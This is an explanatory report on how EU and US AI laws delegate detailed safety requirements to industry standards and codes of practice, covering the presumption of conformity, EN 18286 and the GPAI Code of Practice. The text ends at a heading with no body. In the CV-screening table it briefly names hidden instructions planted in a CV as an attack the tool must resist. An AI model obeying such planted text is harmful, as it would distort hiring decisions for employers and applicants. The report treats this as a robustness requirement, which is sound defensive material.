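# Delegating detailed AI safety requirements to industry-drafted standards under framework legislation

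## Framework laws, technical standards and the presumption of conformity

Many laws on artificial intelligence are framework statutes, which set out what a system or its developer must achieve and leave the technical detail to other documents. Such a law might require an "appropriate level" of accuracy without giving a figure. A private standards body, a group of experts or the regulated company then has to work out what level is appropriate for which system and how to measure it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives much of this work to standards bodies. US state laws on frontier AI (the most capable general models) refer to standards more loosely, through the safety documents that developers must publish.

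Whether this division of labour makes AI safer depends on who writes the detailed requirements, how quickly and precisely they write them, and whether a company that follows them has done what the legislators wanted. European legislators developed this approach in the 1980s for ordinary goods such as machines and toys, and the AI Act reuses it.

### What a standard is and who writes it

A technical standard is a document, usually voluntary, that specifies how to make, test or manage something. EU law defines a standard more narrowly, as a technical specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted for repeated use and that nobody is obliged to follow (*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012*, 2012). This definition excludes a company's in-house rules and an industry group's online guide. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission (Bisconti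 and Galisai, 2026, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*).

Most countries have a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. For Europe as a whole, CEN writes standards for most products, CENELEC for electrical ones, and ETSI for telecommunications. Their worldwide counterparts include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

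Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022) describe in *Standard Setting* how European standards are made. Companies, public authorities and civil society groups join the committees of their national standards body, typically for a fee. The national bodies send experts, who are not paid by CEN or CENELEC, to a European working group that drafts the text by consensus. The national bodies then comment on the draft and later hold a formal vote on it. Where ISO or IEC already has a standard on the subject, European standard-setters usually try to build on it, partly because world trade rules discourage countries from using their own standards to keep out imports.

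### The New Approach of 1985

Until the mid-1980s the European Community, the EU's forerunner, tried to remove trade barriers by writing detailed technical rules into law. Governments had to agree unanimously on each text. In March 1985 the British trade minister Paul Channon told Parliament that harmonisation had "proved disappointingly slow" (Hansard, 1985).

In its 1979 *Cassis de Dijon* judgment, the European Court of Justice ruled on a French blackcurrant liqueur that was too weak to meet a German minimum for alcohol. It held that a member state could keep out goods lawfully sold in another only if they failed some essential requirement, such as one protecting health. Legislators therefore no longer needed to agree on inessential details, because countries could not block goods over them. At the end of January 1985 the European Commission proposed a new method on this basis, "in the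 interests of efficiency and speed", and the governments accepted it just over three months later.

The Council of the European Communities' *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985) has four principles:

1. Legislators lay down only the essential requirements, such as safety, that goods must meet.
2. Standards organisations draw up the technical specifications.
3. Those specifications remain voluntary.
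4. National authorities must presume that goods made to the agreed European standards meet the essential requirements. A producer who works differently has to prove that its goods meet them.

The governments attached two conditions. The standards had to be good enough to deliver the essential requirements, and public authorities had to keep their responsibility for safety. The governments also wanted essential requirements "worded precisely enough" to be legally enforceable, so that a certifier could check a product against them even where no standard existed. CEN's *The 'New Approach'* likewise says that an essential requirement must contain enough for an assessor to work with, even though it names a result to reach or a risk to deal with and leaves the technical solution open so that it doesn't go out of date.

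This design assumes that legislators can separate the aim from the technique, and that the aim can be checked on its own. It also needs a group of products similar enough to share the same essential requirements, with hazards that standards can readily address. Where those conditions held, it saved a great deal of legislation. Some 27 directives on the new model came to cover whole industrial sectors, compared with about 700 traditional directives for industrial products. The old method still largely applied to cars, food and cosmetics.

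Even with shared requirements, inspectors in one country did not necessarily trust a manufacturer in another to have met them. So around 1990 the Community added a common set of alternative procedures for conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law before it goes on sale. These ranged from the manufacturer's own checks to full quality assurance under an outside body. In 2008 the EU brought these elements together in the New Legislative Framework, a package with rules for accrediting the outside bodies and policing goods already on the market, and model clauses for future product laws. The AI Act draws on those clauses.

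Regulation 1025/2012 governs how the Commission works with the standards organisations. The Commission may request a standard and set a deadline, and the organisation has a month to accept or refuse. A harmonised standard is a European standard written in response to such a request to support an EU product law. If the finished text satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a step known as citation. A member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference. The EU requires these standards to be "market-driven" and to take the public interest into account, without ranking the two.

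US law also favors private standards. Under the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, federal agencies must use standards from voluntary consensus bodies, in which interested parties agree on a text through an open process, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives guidance on applying this rule in Circular A-119. An agency that writes its own standard instead must explain why to OMB. The United States has no general equivalent of the fourth European principle. When US regulators want a private standard to have legal force, they commonly incorporate it by reference into a regulation, which makes it binding on everyone the regulation covers.

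### What a toymaker has to prove

Under the fourth principle, the presumption of conformity, anyone who meets a cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, unless the contrary is shown. For example, the Toy Safety Directive of 2009, in its consolidated text (European Union, 2022), requires toys for children under three, and any parts that come off them, to be "of such dimensions as to prevent their being swallowed or inhaled". This requirement contains no measurement, but the European toy standard EN 71-1 supplies one in the form of a small cylinder. According to European Commission guidance, parts released during the specified tests must not fit inside the cylinder. The guidance adds that a part does not count as removable by a child under three if it survives the tests and only an adult could get it off by opening and turning a coiled ring.

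For example, a firm that makes a wooden rattle must always analyse its hazards, such as splinters, small parts and chemicals in the paint, and keep technical documentation for inspectors. If the firm has applied cited standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements, it can check its own production, sign a declaration of conformity and put on the CE mark, the maker's sign that the toy meets EU rules. An inspector who checks the rattle in a shop must start by presuming that it satisfies the requirements those standards cover.

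If the firm prefers its own way of making rattles safe, it need not follow the standard, but it must then submit the toy to a notified body, a testing organisation that a member state has designated. The notified body examines the toy, evaluates the firm's hazard analysis and, if satisfied, issues a certificate, which is reviewed at least every five years. The same route applies if the firm follows the standard only in part, or if no cited standard covers all the hazards.

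The standard is voluntary in that a firm can ignore it without breaking the law, but a toymaker that does so must have its toy examined by an outside body. Some other EU product laws let a maker who has used no harmonised standard prove conformity in its own technical file, without involving an outside body. A standard is more voluntary in practice when the other ways of proving conformity are cheaper.

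The presumption of conformity shifts the burden of evidence without changing the underlying duty. As Bisconti and Galisai describe it, the provider can point to a shared method instead of defending its own line by line. The presumption applies only once a standard has been cited, and only to the requirements the standard covers, which drafters list in an annex. The European Commission therefore overstated its effect when it told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry into AI standards, that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". Authorities can also overturn the presumption. Under the 1985 resolution of the Council of the European Communities, a member state that finds a product dangerous must act against it even if it has proof of conformity. The state must then report whether the maker misapplied the standard or the standard itself was inadequate.

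Legislators can also set particular details themselves. The toy directive itself limits some chemicals. In toys for children under three, for instance, the release of nitrosamines, a group of compounds that includes known carcinogens, must stay below 0.05 milligrams per kilogram. Its successor, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), puts more chemical rules into the law, including general bans on several classes of harmful substance. An evaluation had found the old directive generally effective but weak on chemicals, with many unsafe toys still on sale. The new rules apply from August 2030, according to the European Commission, and they keep the presumption of conformity, so legislators can still leave details such as the swallowing test to a standards committee.

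### Products, tests and management systems

What conformity proves depends on what the standard covers. Some standards require the product to have a specific property. One example is the rule that a loose part must not fit inside the cylinder. Pouget and colleagues give another from food safety, a maximum lead content in parts per million. Anyone with the right equipment can test the finished product and determine whether it complies.

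Other standards set a test method. They specify how to pull at a rattle, how hard and for how long, or how to extract lead from paint and measure it, so that two laboratories testing the same object reach the same result. A test method need not include a pass mark, and without one a company can follow the method exactly and still report a terrible score. Many documents combine a method with a limit, as EN 71-1 does.

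Management standards set how a company runs itself, including who is responsible for risk, what staff record, how they handle complaints and when they review their procedures. The best known is ISO 9001, on quality management. Its counterpart for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in 2023. EU product law has long accommodated such standards, because under the more demanding conformity assessment procedures, assessors examine the manufacturer's quality system as well as, or instead of, individual products. This approach makes sense for a factory that makes thousands of identical valves, but a management standard certificate is evidence about the organisation. A company can follow every procedure the standard requires and still sell a dangerous product if its staff judged the danger acceptable or failed to see it.

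The distinction matters for AI because general AI standards tend to specify processes. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a standard for all AI systems can require risk management, documentation and robustness tests, but cannot set performance thresholds that suit every sector. A rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis.

### How much legal weight a standard can carry

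A standard's legal force comes from the law or court that uses it, not from the standard's own text. British practice since Brexit illustrates this. A CE-marked product that follows an EU-cited standard enjoys the presumption of conformity in France. It generally does not in Great Britain, according to the UK government's *Using harmonised standards for placing CE marked products in Great Britain* (2025). There, the presumption applies to products that carry the UKCA mark and follow standards designated for Great Britain.

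From weakest to strongest, a standard can have the following kinds of legal weight:

| Legal weight | A company that follows the standard | A company that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Mere reference | gains no fixed legal advantage | may have to explain its choice |
| Evidence of care | can cite the standard in court to show that it acted reasonably | can try to show reasonable care in another way |
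| Safe harbour | escapes some or all liability | loses that protection but breaks no rule |
| Presumption of conformity | counts as meeting the requirements covered, unless someone shows the contrary | must prove by other means that it meets them |
| Binding rule | has met that rule | breaks the law |

Toys appear at two levels of the table. In the EU, the toy standard carries a presumption of conformity, while in the United States, Congress made the private toy standard ASTM F963 mandatory in 2008. An Ohio law of 2018 is an example of a safe harbour. It gives businesses a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to one of several listed frameworks, but it does not require anyone to adopt such a programme. Laws that require a frontier developer to describe how it takes standards into account, without prescribing a standard, are near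 the top of the table, at the level of mere reference.

This rough order ranks standards by how far they settle what the law requires of a company. A company worried about being sued might rank them differently, because a complete safe harbour can protect it better in court than a presumption of conformity. The presumption applies only to the product rules, and claims for compensation fall under separate law. The EU's toy directive, for example, expressly leaves EU product liability law untouched, so the maker of a rattle that passes every test in the standard may still have to pay for an injury.

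## How a standard gains legal effect under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates the riskiest uses of AI in much the same way as the toy directive regulates rattles. Its strictest product rules apply to high-risk AI systems. Some of these form part of products that already need a safety check, such as medical devices. Others serve a purpose on the list in the Act's Annex III, which includes sorting job applications and identifying people by their faces. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, has to meet requirements on:

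- risk management (Article 9)
- data (Article 10)
- technical documentation (Article 11)
- logging (Article 12)
- information for the organisations that use the system (Article 13)
- human oversight (Article 14)
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15)

Article 17 also requires the provider to run a quality management system, a set of written procedures covering work from design to the reporting of serious incidents.

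Providers do not have to meet these requirements yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Work on the standards began well before that, and by October 2026 it had produced one cited standard, EN 18286 on quality management.

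### The Commission's request

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, in decision C(2023)3215 (M/593), while the AI Act was still a bill. The two organisations accepted and had until April 2025 to deliver, according to a presentation in a Council of the EU document. Because legislators had since settled the Act's final text and the drafting was running late, the Commission replaced the request in June 2025 with C(2025)3871 (M/613). This *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, which the drafters also missed. The new request expires on 28 February 2027.

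The new request covers the same ten subjects as the old one. Risk management, data, logging, transparency and human oversight each match a single article. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are separate subjects, but all three fall under Article 15. The other two are quality management, under Article 17, and conformity assessment procedures, under Article 43. Technical documentation, which Article 11 requires, has no standard of its own. The Commission told CEN and CENELEC to cover it in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management.

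The request also requires the standards to include, where applicable, test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". The standards must reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as what practitioners accept as good practice. That need not include the latest research, so a standard can omit a promising new safety technique until the field has adopted it.

The Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, and in its request the Commission asks the standards bodies to write specifications "ensuring an appropriate level of accuracy". Providers are to choose suitable measures of accuracy, declare them and check them reliably. Where justified, the standards should also offer measures for particular kinds of system. Neither the legislators nor the Commission has set a figure, and the committee can leave much of the choice to the provider.

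CEN and CENELEC may build on international standards only where these fit the Act's definitions and aims. The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, did not fit well enough, and asked for a new quality management standard.

### Drafting, enquiry and vote

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, their joint technical committee on AI, in June 2021. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers but do not write its standards. One of the committee's working groups drafted EN 18286. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

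The draft of EN 18286 went to public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to CEN's catalogue entry, *prEN 18286* (2025), where "pr" marks a draft. The committee can still change anything at this stage. In the enquiry text, part of which appears in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), quality can mean compliance with all the AI Act requirements that apply to providers. This meaning is unusual; ISO 9001, the general quality standard, is largely about satisfying customers.

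The draft has clauses on finding out which rules apply, assigning responsibilities, managing data, testing the system, controlling later changes, monitoring the system after sale and reporting serious incidents. An annex gives guidance on consulting people about their fundamental rights. The law firm CMS, in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, describes the draft as translating Article 17 into controls that organisations can implement and audit.

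The national bodies' formal vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, and CEN and CENELEC approved the standard. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July. CEN and CENELEC had agreed in October 2025 that some AI standards could skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki, but EN 18286 still went through it.

A company could now buy and follow EN 18286, but without citation this created no presumption of conformity. The delay between adoption and legal effect is justified because the standards bodies can in theory adopt texts that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong", as Smith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*.

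### Assessment and citation

The European Commission must next check that the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, as the Commission's *OJEU CITATION EC CHECKLIST* sets out. The Commission can also cite a standard with a restriction, for example by excluding a clause that is too weak. A company that follows the excluded clause gets no presumption of conformity for it.

The Commission cited EN 18286 in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The standard took effect for the purposes of the AI Act on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission announced the citation five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The process took just under a year from enquiry to citation, and almost three and a half years from the first request.

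These steps may change for later standards. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to repeal and replace Regulation 1025/2012 (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). The Commission aims to make standardisation faster and give smaller companies more of a voice (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). The existing procedure applies until legislators adopt a replacement.

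### How far the presumption reaches

Article 40 of the AI Act requires authorities to presume that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to a cited standard or part of one. This presumption of conformity applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", so a provider can comply fully with a cited standard and still have no presumption for most of the Act.

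Annex Z of a standard lists what the standard covers and matches its clauses to provisions of the law. The draft of EN 18286 labels its version, Annex ZA, "informative", meaning that it contains no instructions to follow. The annex is still the most important page of the standard for a lawyer. Training slides in CEN's *The Annex Z* (2024) list a failure to match clauses properly to legal requirements among the critical findings by assessors that make a draft non-compliant.

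Suppose a logging standard specifies how a system should record events that might reveal a danger, but has no clause on the logs that Article 12 also requires to help the provider monitor the system after sale. The standard's Annex Z must indicate this gap. A provider that follows the whole standard gets a presumption of conformity only for the first kind of record and needs its own evidence for the second.

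The 2025 request has several rules to stop drafters from overstating coverage:

- The standard must separate the clauses that are necessary for legal compliance from the rest.
- If it covers a requirement only in part, Annex Z must identify what is missing.
- A clause that merely refers the reader to another standard cannot claim the coverage of that other standard.
- If a standard works only in combination with another, it must state this clearly.
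- Where its definitions differ from those in the Act, Annex Z must state that the Act's definitions prevail.

The last rule matters because engineers and legislators often use the same word differently. The risks that providers must manage under the AI Act include risks to people's fundamental rights. A standard that used a definition of risk from business management, where the harm may be a loss to the company, could lead a provider to analyse the wrong harms.

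Article 40 does not clearly attach a presumption of conformity to EN 18286, the quality management standard. As adopted in 2024, the article attaches the presumption for high-risk systems to the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, while quality management falls under Article 17, in a separate section on providers' duties. The 2025 request has the same mismatch, because the Commission asks for a standard on Article 17 but describes the presumption as one for Articles 9 to 15. Read literally, this wording would make conformity with EN 18286 good evidence that a provider meets Article 17, but would not create a formal presumption. However, standards are cited to create a presumption, so the Commission's decision to cite this one suggests a broader reading. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* likewise presents the standard as a clearer route to demonstrating conformity, especially with Article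 17.

Even on the broader reading, most of the Act remains uncovered. As of early December 2026, the only cited standard is EN 18286, which deals with Article 17. No cited standard is devoted to risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity or the conformity assessment procedures in Article 43. Technical documentation is partly covered at most. The draft of EN 18286 has a clause on product documentation, but a provider gains a presumption of conformity with Article 11 only if Annex ZA lists that article as covered and the Commission has accepted the listing.

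Article 40 also allows for standards on general-purpose AI models, the broadly capable models on which companies build many different products. The 2025 request does not cover these models. Their providers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice instead, but the Commission describes the presumption of conformity as unique to harmonised standards.

### When the Commission can write the rules itself

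Article 41 gives the Commission a fallback in the form of common specifications, technical rules that it adopts itself after consulting an advisory forum and a committee of member states. Legislators limited this power so that the Commission would not routinely bypass the standards bodies. It can use the power for high-risk systems only if it has requested a standard and one of these things has happened:

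- No standards organisation accepted the request.
- The organisations missed the deadline.
- The standards do not deal adequately with fundamental rights.
- The standards do not comply with the request.

There must also be no cited standard for the requirement and no prospect of one within a reasonable period. For Articles 9 to 15, the missed deadline of August 2025 seems to satisfy the first part of this test. The second part is harder to judge, because JTC 21 is still working on the standards and the Act does not define a reasonable period. If the standards are repeatedly delayed but always seem close to completion, the Commission could therefore be unable to act.

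The Commission's common specifications create the same presumption of conformity as cited standards, and only for the requirements they cover. A provider may depart from them but must then justify its own solution as at least equivalent, so they are a benchmark even for providers that don't follow them. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the corresponding common specifications, so they are a stopgap until the work returns to the standards bodies.

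### When a standard decides who checks the system

A toy maker that follows cited standards can avoid an outside examination. Article 43 of the AI Act offers the same benefit for only some high-risk systems. For most purposes in Annex III, including recruitment, education and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system whether or not it has applied any standard. This procedure, called internal control, involves no notified body.

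Biometric systems are different. This group includes systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions, where the Act permits such uses at all. If the provider has applied harmonised standards in demonstrating that it meets Articles 8 to 15, it can choose between internal control and a notified body. The notified body would examine its quality management system and technical documentation. The provider has no choice, and must use the outside procedure, in any of these cases:

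- No harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available.
- The provider has not applied the standard, or has applied only part of it.
- Common specifications exist but the provider has not applied them.
- The Commission cited the standard with a restriction, in which case the outside check concerns the restricted part.

A company that wants to sell a system for recognising faces in a stadium would need an outside assessor today even if it applied every clause of EN 18286, because no cited standard covers the requirements for the system itself. If the Commission cites standards for all of those requirements, the company could apply them in full and assess its own product. Completing the standards would therefore remove a compulsory outside check, even though the technology and its dangers would be the same.

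Legislators evidently assumed that an independent examination is less necessary when a provider fully applies a good standard. This is plausible for the toy cylinder, since two people who try to fit the same part into it will usually agree on the result, but less so for a standard that lets the provider choose its own measure of accuracy and decide what score is good enough. The case for letting biometric providers assess themselves therefore depends on how precise the future standards are.

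As an exception, the market surveillance authority, a public body that enforces product rules, acts as the notified body when the outside procedure applies to a system intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, the provider generally follows the assessment procedure in those laws. If such a law lets a manufacturer avoid an outside assessor by applying harmonised standards, the AI Act allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the requirements for high-risk AI.

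### Selling a CV-screening tool

A hypothetical firm sells employers software that ranks job applicants by scoring each one from their CV. Annex III of the Act lists systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so the tool may be high-risk. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts a system that profiles people. This tool profiles applicants by evaluating them from their personal data, so it cannot be exempt.

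The firm applies EN 18286 in full and no other standard. If the postponed requirements already applied, its position would be as follows, assuming that citation gives the standard a presumption for Article 17:

| Provision | What EN 18286 gives the firm | What the firm must prove by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Procedures for handling risks, but no presumption | It identified foreseeable harms, such as unfair rejection of older applicants, and reduced them to an acceptable level |
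| Article 10, data | Procedures for managing data, but no presumption | Its data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and it looked for and dealt with bias |
| Article 11, technical documentation | Procedures for documentation, and a presumption only where Annex ZA covers this article | Its technical file is complete and up to date |
| Article 12, logging | No presumption | The tool automatically records the events needed to trace problems |
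| Article 13, information for users | No presumption | The instructions let a recruiter interpret a score and understand the tool's limits |
| Article 14, human oversight | No presumption | A recruiter can question a score and override it |
| Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Procedures for testing, but no presumption | The scores are accurate enough for their purpose, and the tool resists errors and attacks, such as hidden instructions in a CV |
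| Article 17, quality management | A presumption for everything Annex ZA covers | It meets any part of the article that the annex leaves out |

The difference between having a procedure and meeting a requirement is clearest for data. Say the firm trained its tool on old hiring records from companies that seldom interviewed anyone over 50. Following its procedures, the firm recorded where the CVs came from, had a manager approve their use and kept the paperwork. An inspector would begin by presuming that the quality management system meets Article 17, but she would not have to presume that the CVs are representative or that the firm has properly addressed the bias against older applicants.

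To satisfy her on Article 10, the firm might compare the ages in its records with those of people who apply for such jobs today. It might also alter only the dates that reveal an applicant's age in a set of CVs and check whether the scores change. The Act does not prescribe either test. The firm can use an international standard, a method from the research literature or one of its own, but it has to explain why the method is suitable and why the result is good enough.

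EN 18286 still helps organise this work. Under Article 17, a quality management system must include the risk management system that Article 9 requires and specify how the provider will meet any requirements that harmonised standards do not fully cover. A firm that follows Article 17 carefully will therefore have a written plan for each gap in the table. The firm still needs evidence from the tool itself to determine whether the plan worked.

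Article 42 creates two further presumptions that do not depend on harmonised standards. If the firm trains and tests its tool on data that reflect the setting in which employers will use it, authorities must presume that the tool meets Article 10's requirement to take account of that setting. This presumption does not cover bias in the data. A certificate from an official EU cybersecurity scheme can also create a presumption that the tool meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent the certificate covers them, but it does not show that the scores are accurate.

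The firm then carries out internal control. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, for which it can rely on EN 18286. Next, it examines its technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets Articles 8 to 15. Finally, it checks that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. The documentation must list the harmonised standards the firm has applied and describe the firm's own solutions for requirements that no applied standard covers, so most of it will consist of the firm's own arguments and test results.

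If the firm concludes that the tool complies, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. It must keep the documentation for ten years in case an authority asks for it. Applying EN 18286 makes one part of the firm's case easier to defend, but the firm could have used the same self-assessment procedure without the standard. Either way, it can put the tool on the market without an outside examination.

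## How laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks refer to standards

The CV-screening firm has one cited standard to work with, but the company that built the language model inside such a tool has none. The AI Act and several US states place separate duties on developers of the most capable models. Much depends in both places on the safety framework, a document in which the developer describes how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The laws mention standards mainly as something the developer can draw on when writing and applying its framework.

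### Articles 55 and 56 of the AI Act

The EU calls these models general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The category covers models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

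Article 55 gives the providers of these models four duties:

- to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- to assess and reduce systemic risks
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- to protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks

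The evaluations must follow standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but the article does not name any.

Article 55 offers several ways to show compliance. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers "may rely on codes of practice" until a harmonised standard is published. Following that standard then gives them a presumption of conformity for the duties it covers. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the AI Office must first have assessed the standard as suitable. *Article 55.2*, from myctrl.tools, says that a provider that uses neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

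| Way of showing compliance | Available in December 2026 | What it gives the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | No | A presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers |
| Code of practice | Yes | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption |
| Other adequate means | Yes | No advance recognition; the provider has to explain its measures and the Commission judges them |

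Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite providers and national authorities to help draw up a code of practice, while civil society, academics and other companies "may support the process". A code should contain commitments or measures and, where appropriate, indicators for judging whether they work. The amended *Article 56* also requires the AI Office to encourage revisions in light of emerging standards, so legislators evidently saw a code as an interim step towards standards.

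### Who wrote the Code of Practice

Work on the Code began in July 2024. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting, and more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and national governments took part. The experts held three rounds of consultation, with over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. Companies could therefore contest any part of the text, but the independent experts wrote it. In JTC 21, by contrast, experts sent by the national standards bodies draft the text by consensus.

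The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, almost ten weeks after the Act's deadline. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk. Nine of the thirteen experts signed that chapter as chairs or vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake.

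The chapter's first commitment is to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. According to Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the framework must give a high-level description of how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risks, together with:

- the points during a model's life at which the company will run extra, lighter evaluations, and why it chose them
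- its criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including a series of risk tiers
- the safeguards it would need at each tier
- its estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far
- whether and how governments and other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead with a model
- who in the company is responsible for which part of the work
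- how it will update the framework

For example, a developer might define a tier at which a model could guide a beginner through making a known pathogen. The developer would then have to justify that tier, describe the safeguards such a model needs and estimate when one of its models will reach that tier. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The passage on frameworks does not itself set the level of help that defines the tier.

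The company must finalise its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Before the launch, it must also carry out a full risk assessment, which involves identifying the systemic risks, analysing each one and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the company adds safeguards and starts again. At least once a year after that, it must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has kept to it.

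Standards play a small part in this chapter of the Code. Under its preamble, signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" to the extent that these cover the chapter's provisions, but no standards are listed. The Code also allows signatories to use other methods if they can demonstrate equal or better safety with greater efficiency.

### What a signature changes in law

The Commission concluded in August 2025 that the Code was adequate under Article 56 and contributed to the proper application of the Act. The AI Board, which represents the member states, made its own assessment, and both it and the Commission have confirmed the Code as an adequate voluntary tool, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Digital Policy Alert notes that the Commission left the Code open to later evaluation and changes.

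As adopted in 2024, the Act also let the Commission approve a code by implementing act, a binding decision that would have given the code "general validity within the Union". In July 2026, the European Union replaced the paragraph granting this power with one that does not include it. The new paragraph makes the Commission responsible for assessing codes, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and for publishing the result. The Commission can still impose its own binding common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate, but an adequate code stays voluntary.

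Companies that sign the Code "signal their intent to adhere" to it, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). In return, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they adhere to it. The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta is not on the list.

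Signing the Code does not create a presumption of conformity. Its statement of objectives states that even full adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) overstates the Code's effect by describing it as a way to create a "presumption of compliance". The Code gives a provider a clear way to argue that it complies, but the Commission can still find the argument insufficient.

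In practice the lack of a presumption may matter little, because the Commission mostly checks signatories against the Code. Signing is voluntary, but the Code is also a reference point for companies that don't sign. The Commission expects non-signatories to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures and accounting for the gaps. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, since the AI Office will know less about how they work.

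### Details the Code leaves to developers

The Code expands a few sentences of law into requirements for companies, but some of its own provisions also need more detail before companies can carry them out. Commitment 8, for example, covers responsibility for systemic risk within a company. Its Measure 8.1 divides the work into four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The company must allocate all four and describe the allocation in its framework.

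When assigning the Code's risk responsibilities to particular people, a company might wonder whether the manager who owns a risk can also help to assure the board that it is under control, or how independent the people providing assurance must be. In October 2026, fifteen months after the Code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examined how to interpret Commitment 8 and found that Measure 8.1 most needed clarification. It interprets the text as lawyers interpret statutes, by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose. It then draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a detailed checklist, adding guidance on a Code that itself explains the Act.

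Discretion over how to measure a danger is harder for a regulator to deal with than an unclear division of responsibilities, which is at least visible on paper. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that the existing requirements give providers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and report biological risks. Companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so their results are hard to compare.

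To evaluate biological risk, one developer might measure how much further beginners get in a laboratory task with its model than with only a search engine. Another might give its model written questions and compare its answers with specialists' answers. Even if both do this carefully, the AI Office could not tell from their reports which model is more dangerous.

GovAI makes nine recommendations to narrow this discretion, including a standard format for reporting biological uplift (how much a model adds to what a person could do without it) and a specified response for each capability threshold. Some depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. The recommendations are close to what one would expect in a technical standard, so they show roughly how much a standard for these models would have to add.

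Martino Lena gives an example from a published evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refused a task during testing, testers couldn't tell whether it was able to do the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes because it preferred overestimating a dangerous capability to missing one. This was the cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it. But Martino Lena argues that the company was choosing which error to prefer, and that nothing obliged it to present the decision that way. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the steps at which such judgements arise, so that companies have to report them in a comparable way while still making the judgements themselves.

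The law firm Paul Weiss observes that the final Code gives less detail than the drafts did on what a framework should include, and relies more on general principles. The firm suggests that the Commission may be hoping for a "market-led consensus" on the rest.

### Testing the Code before requesting standards

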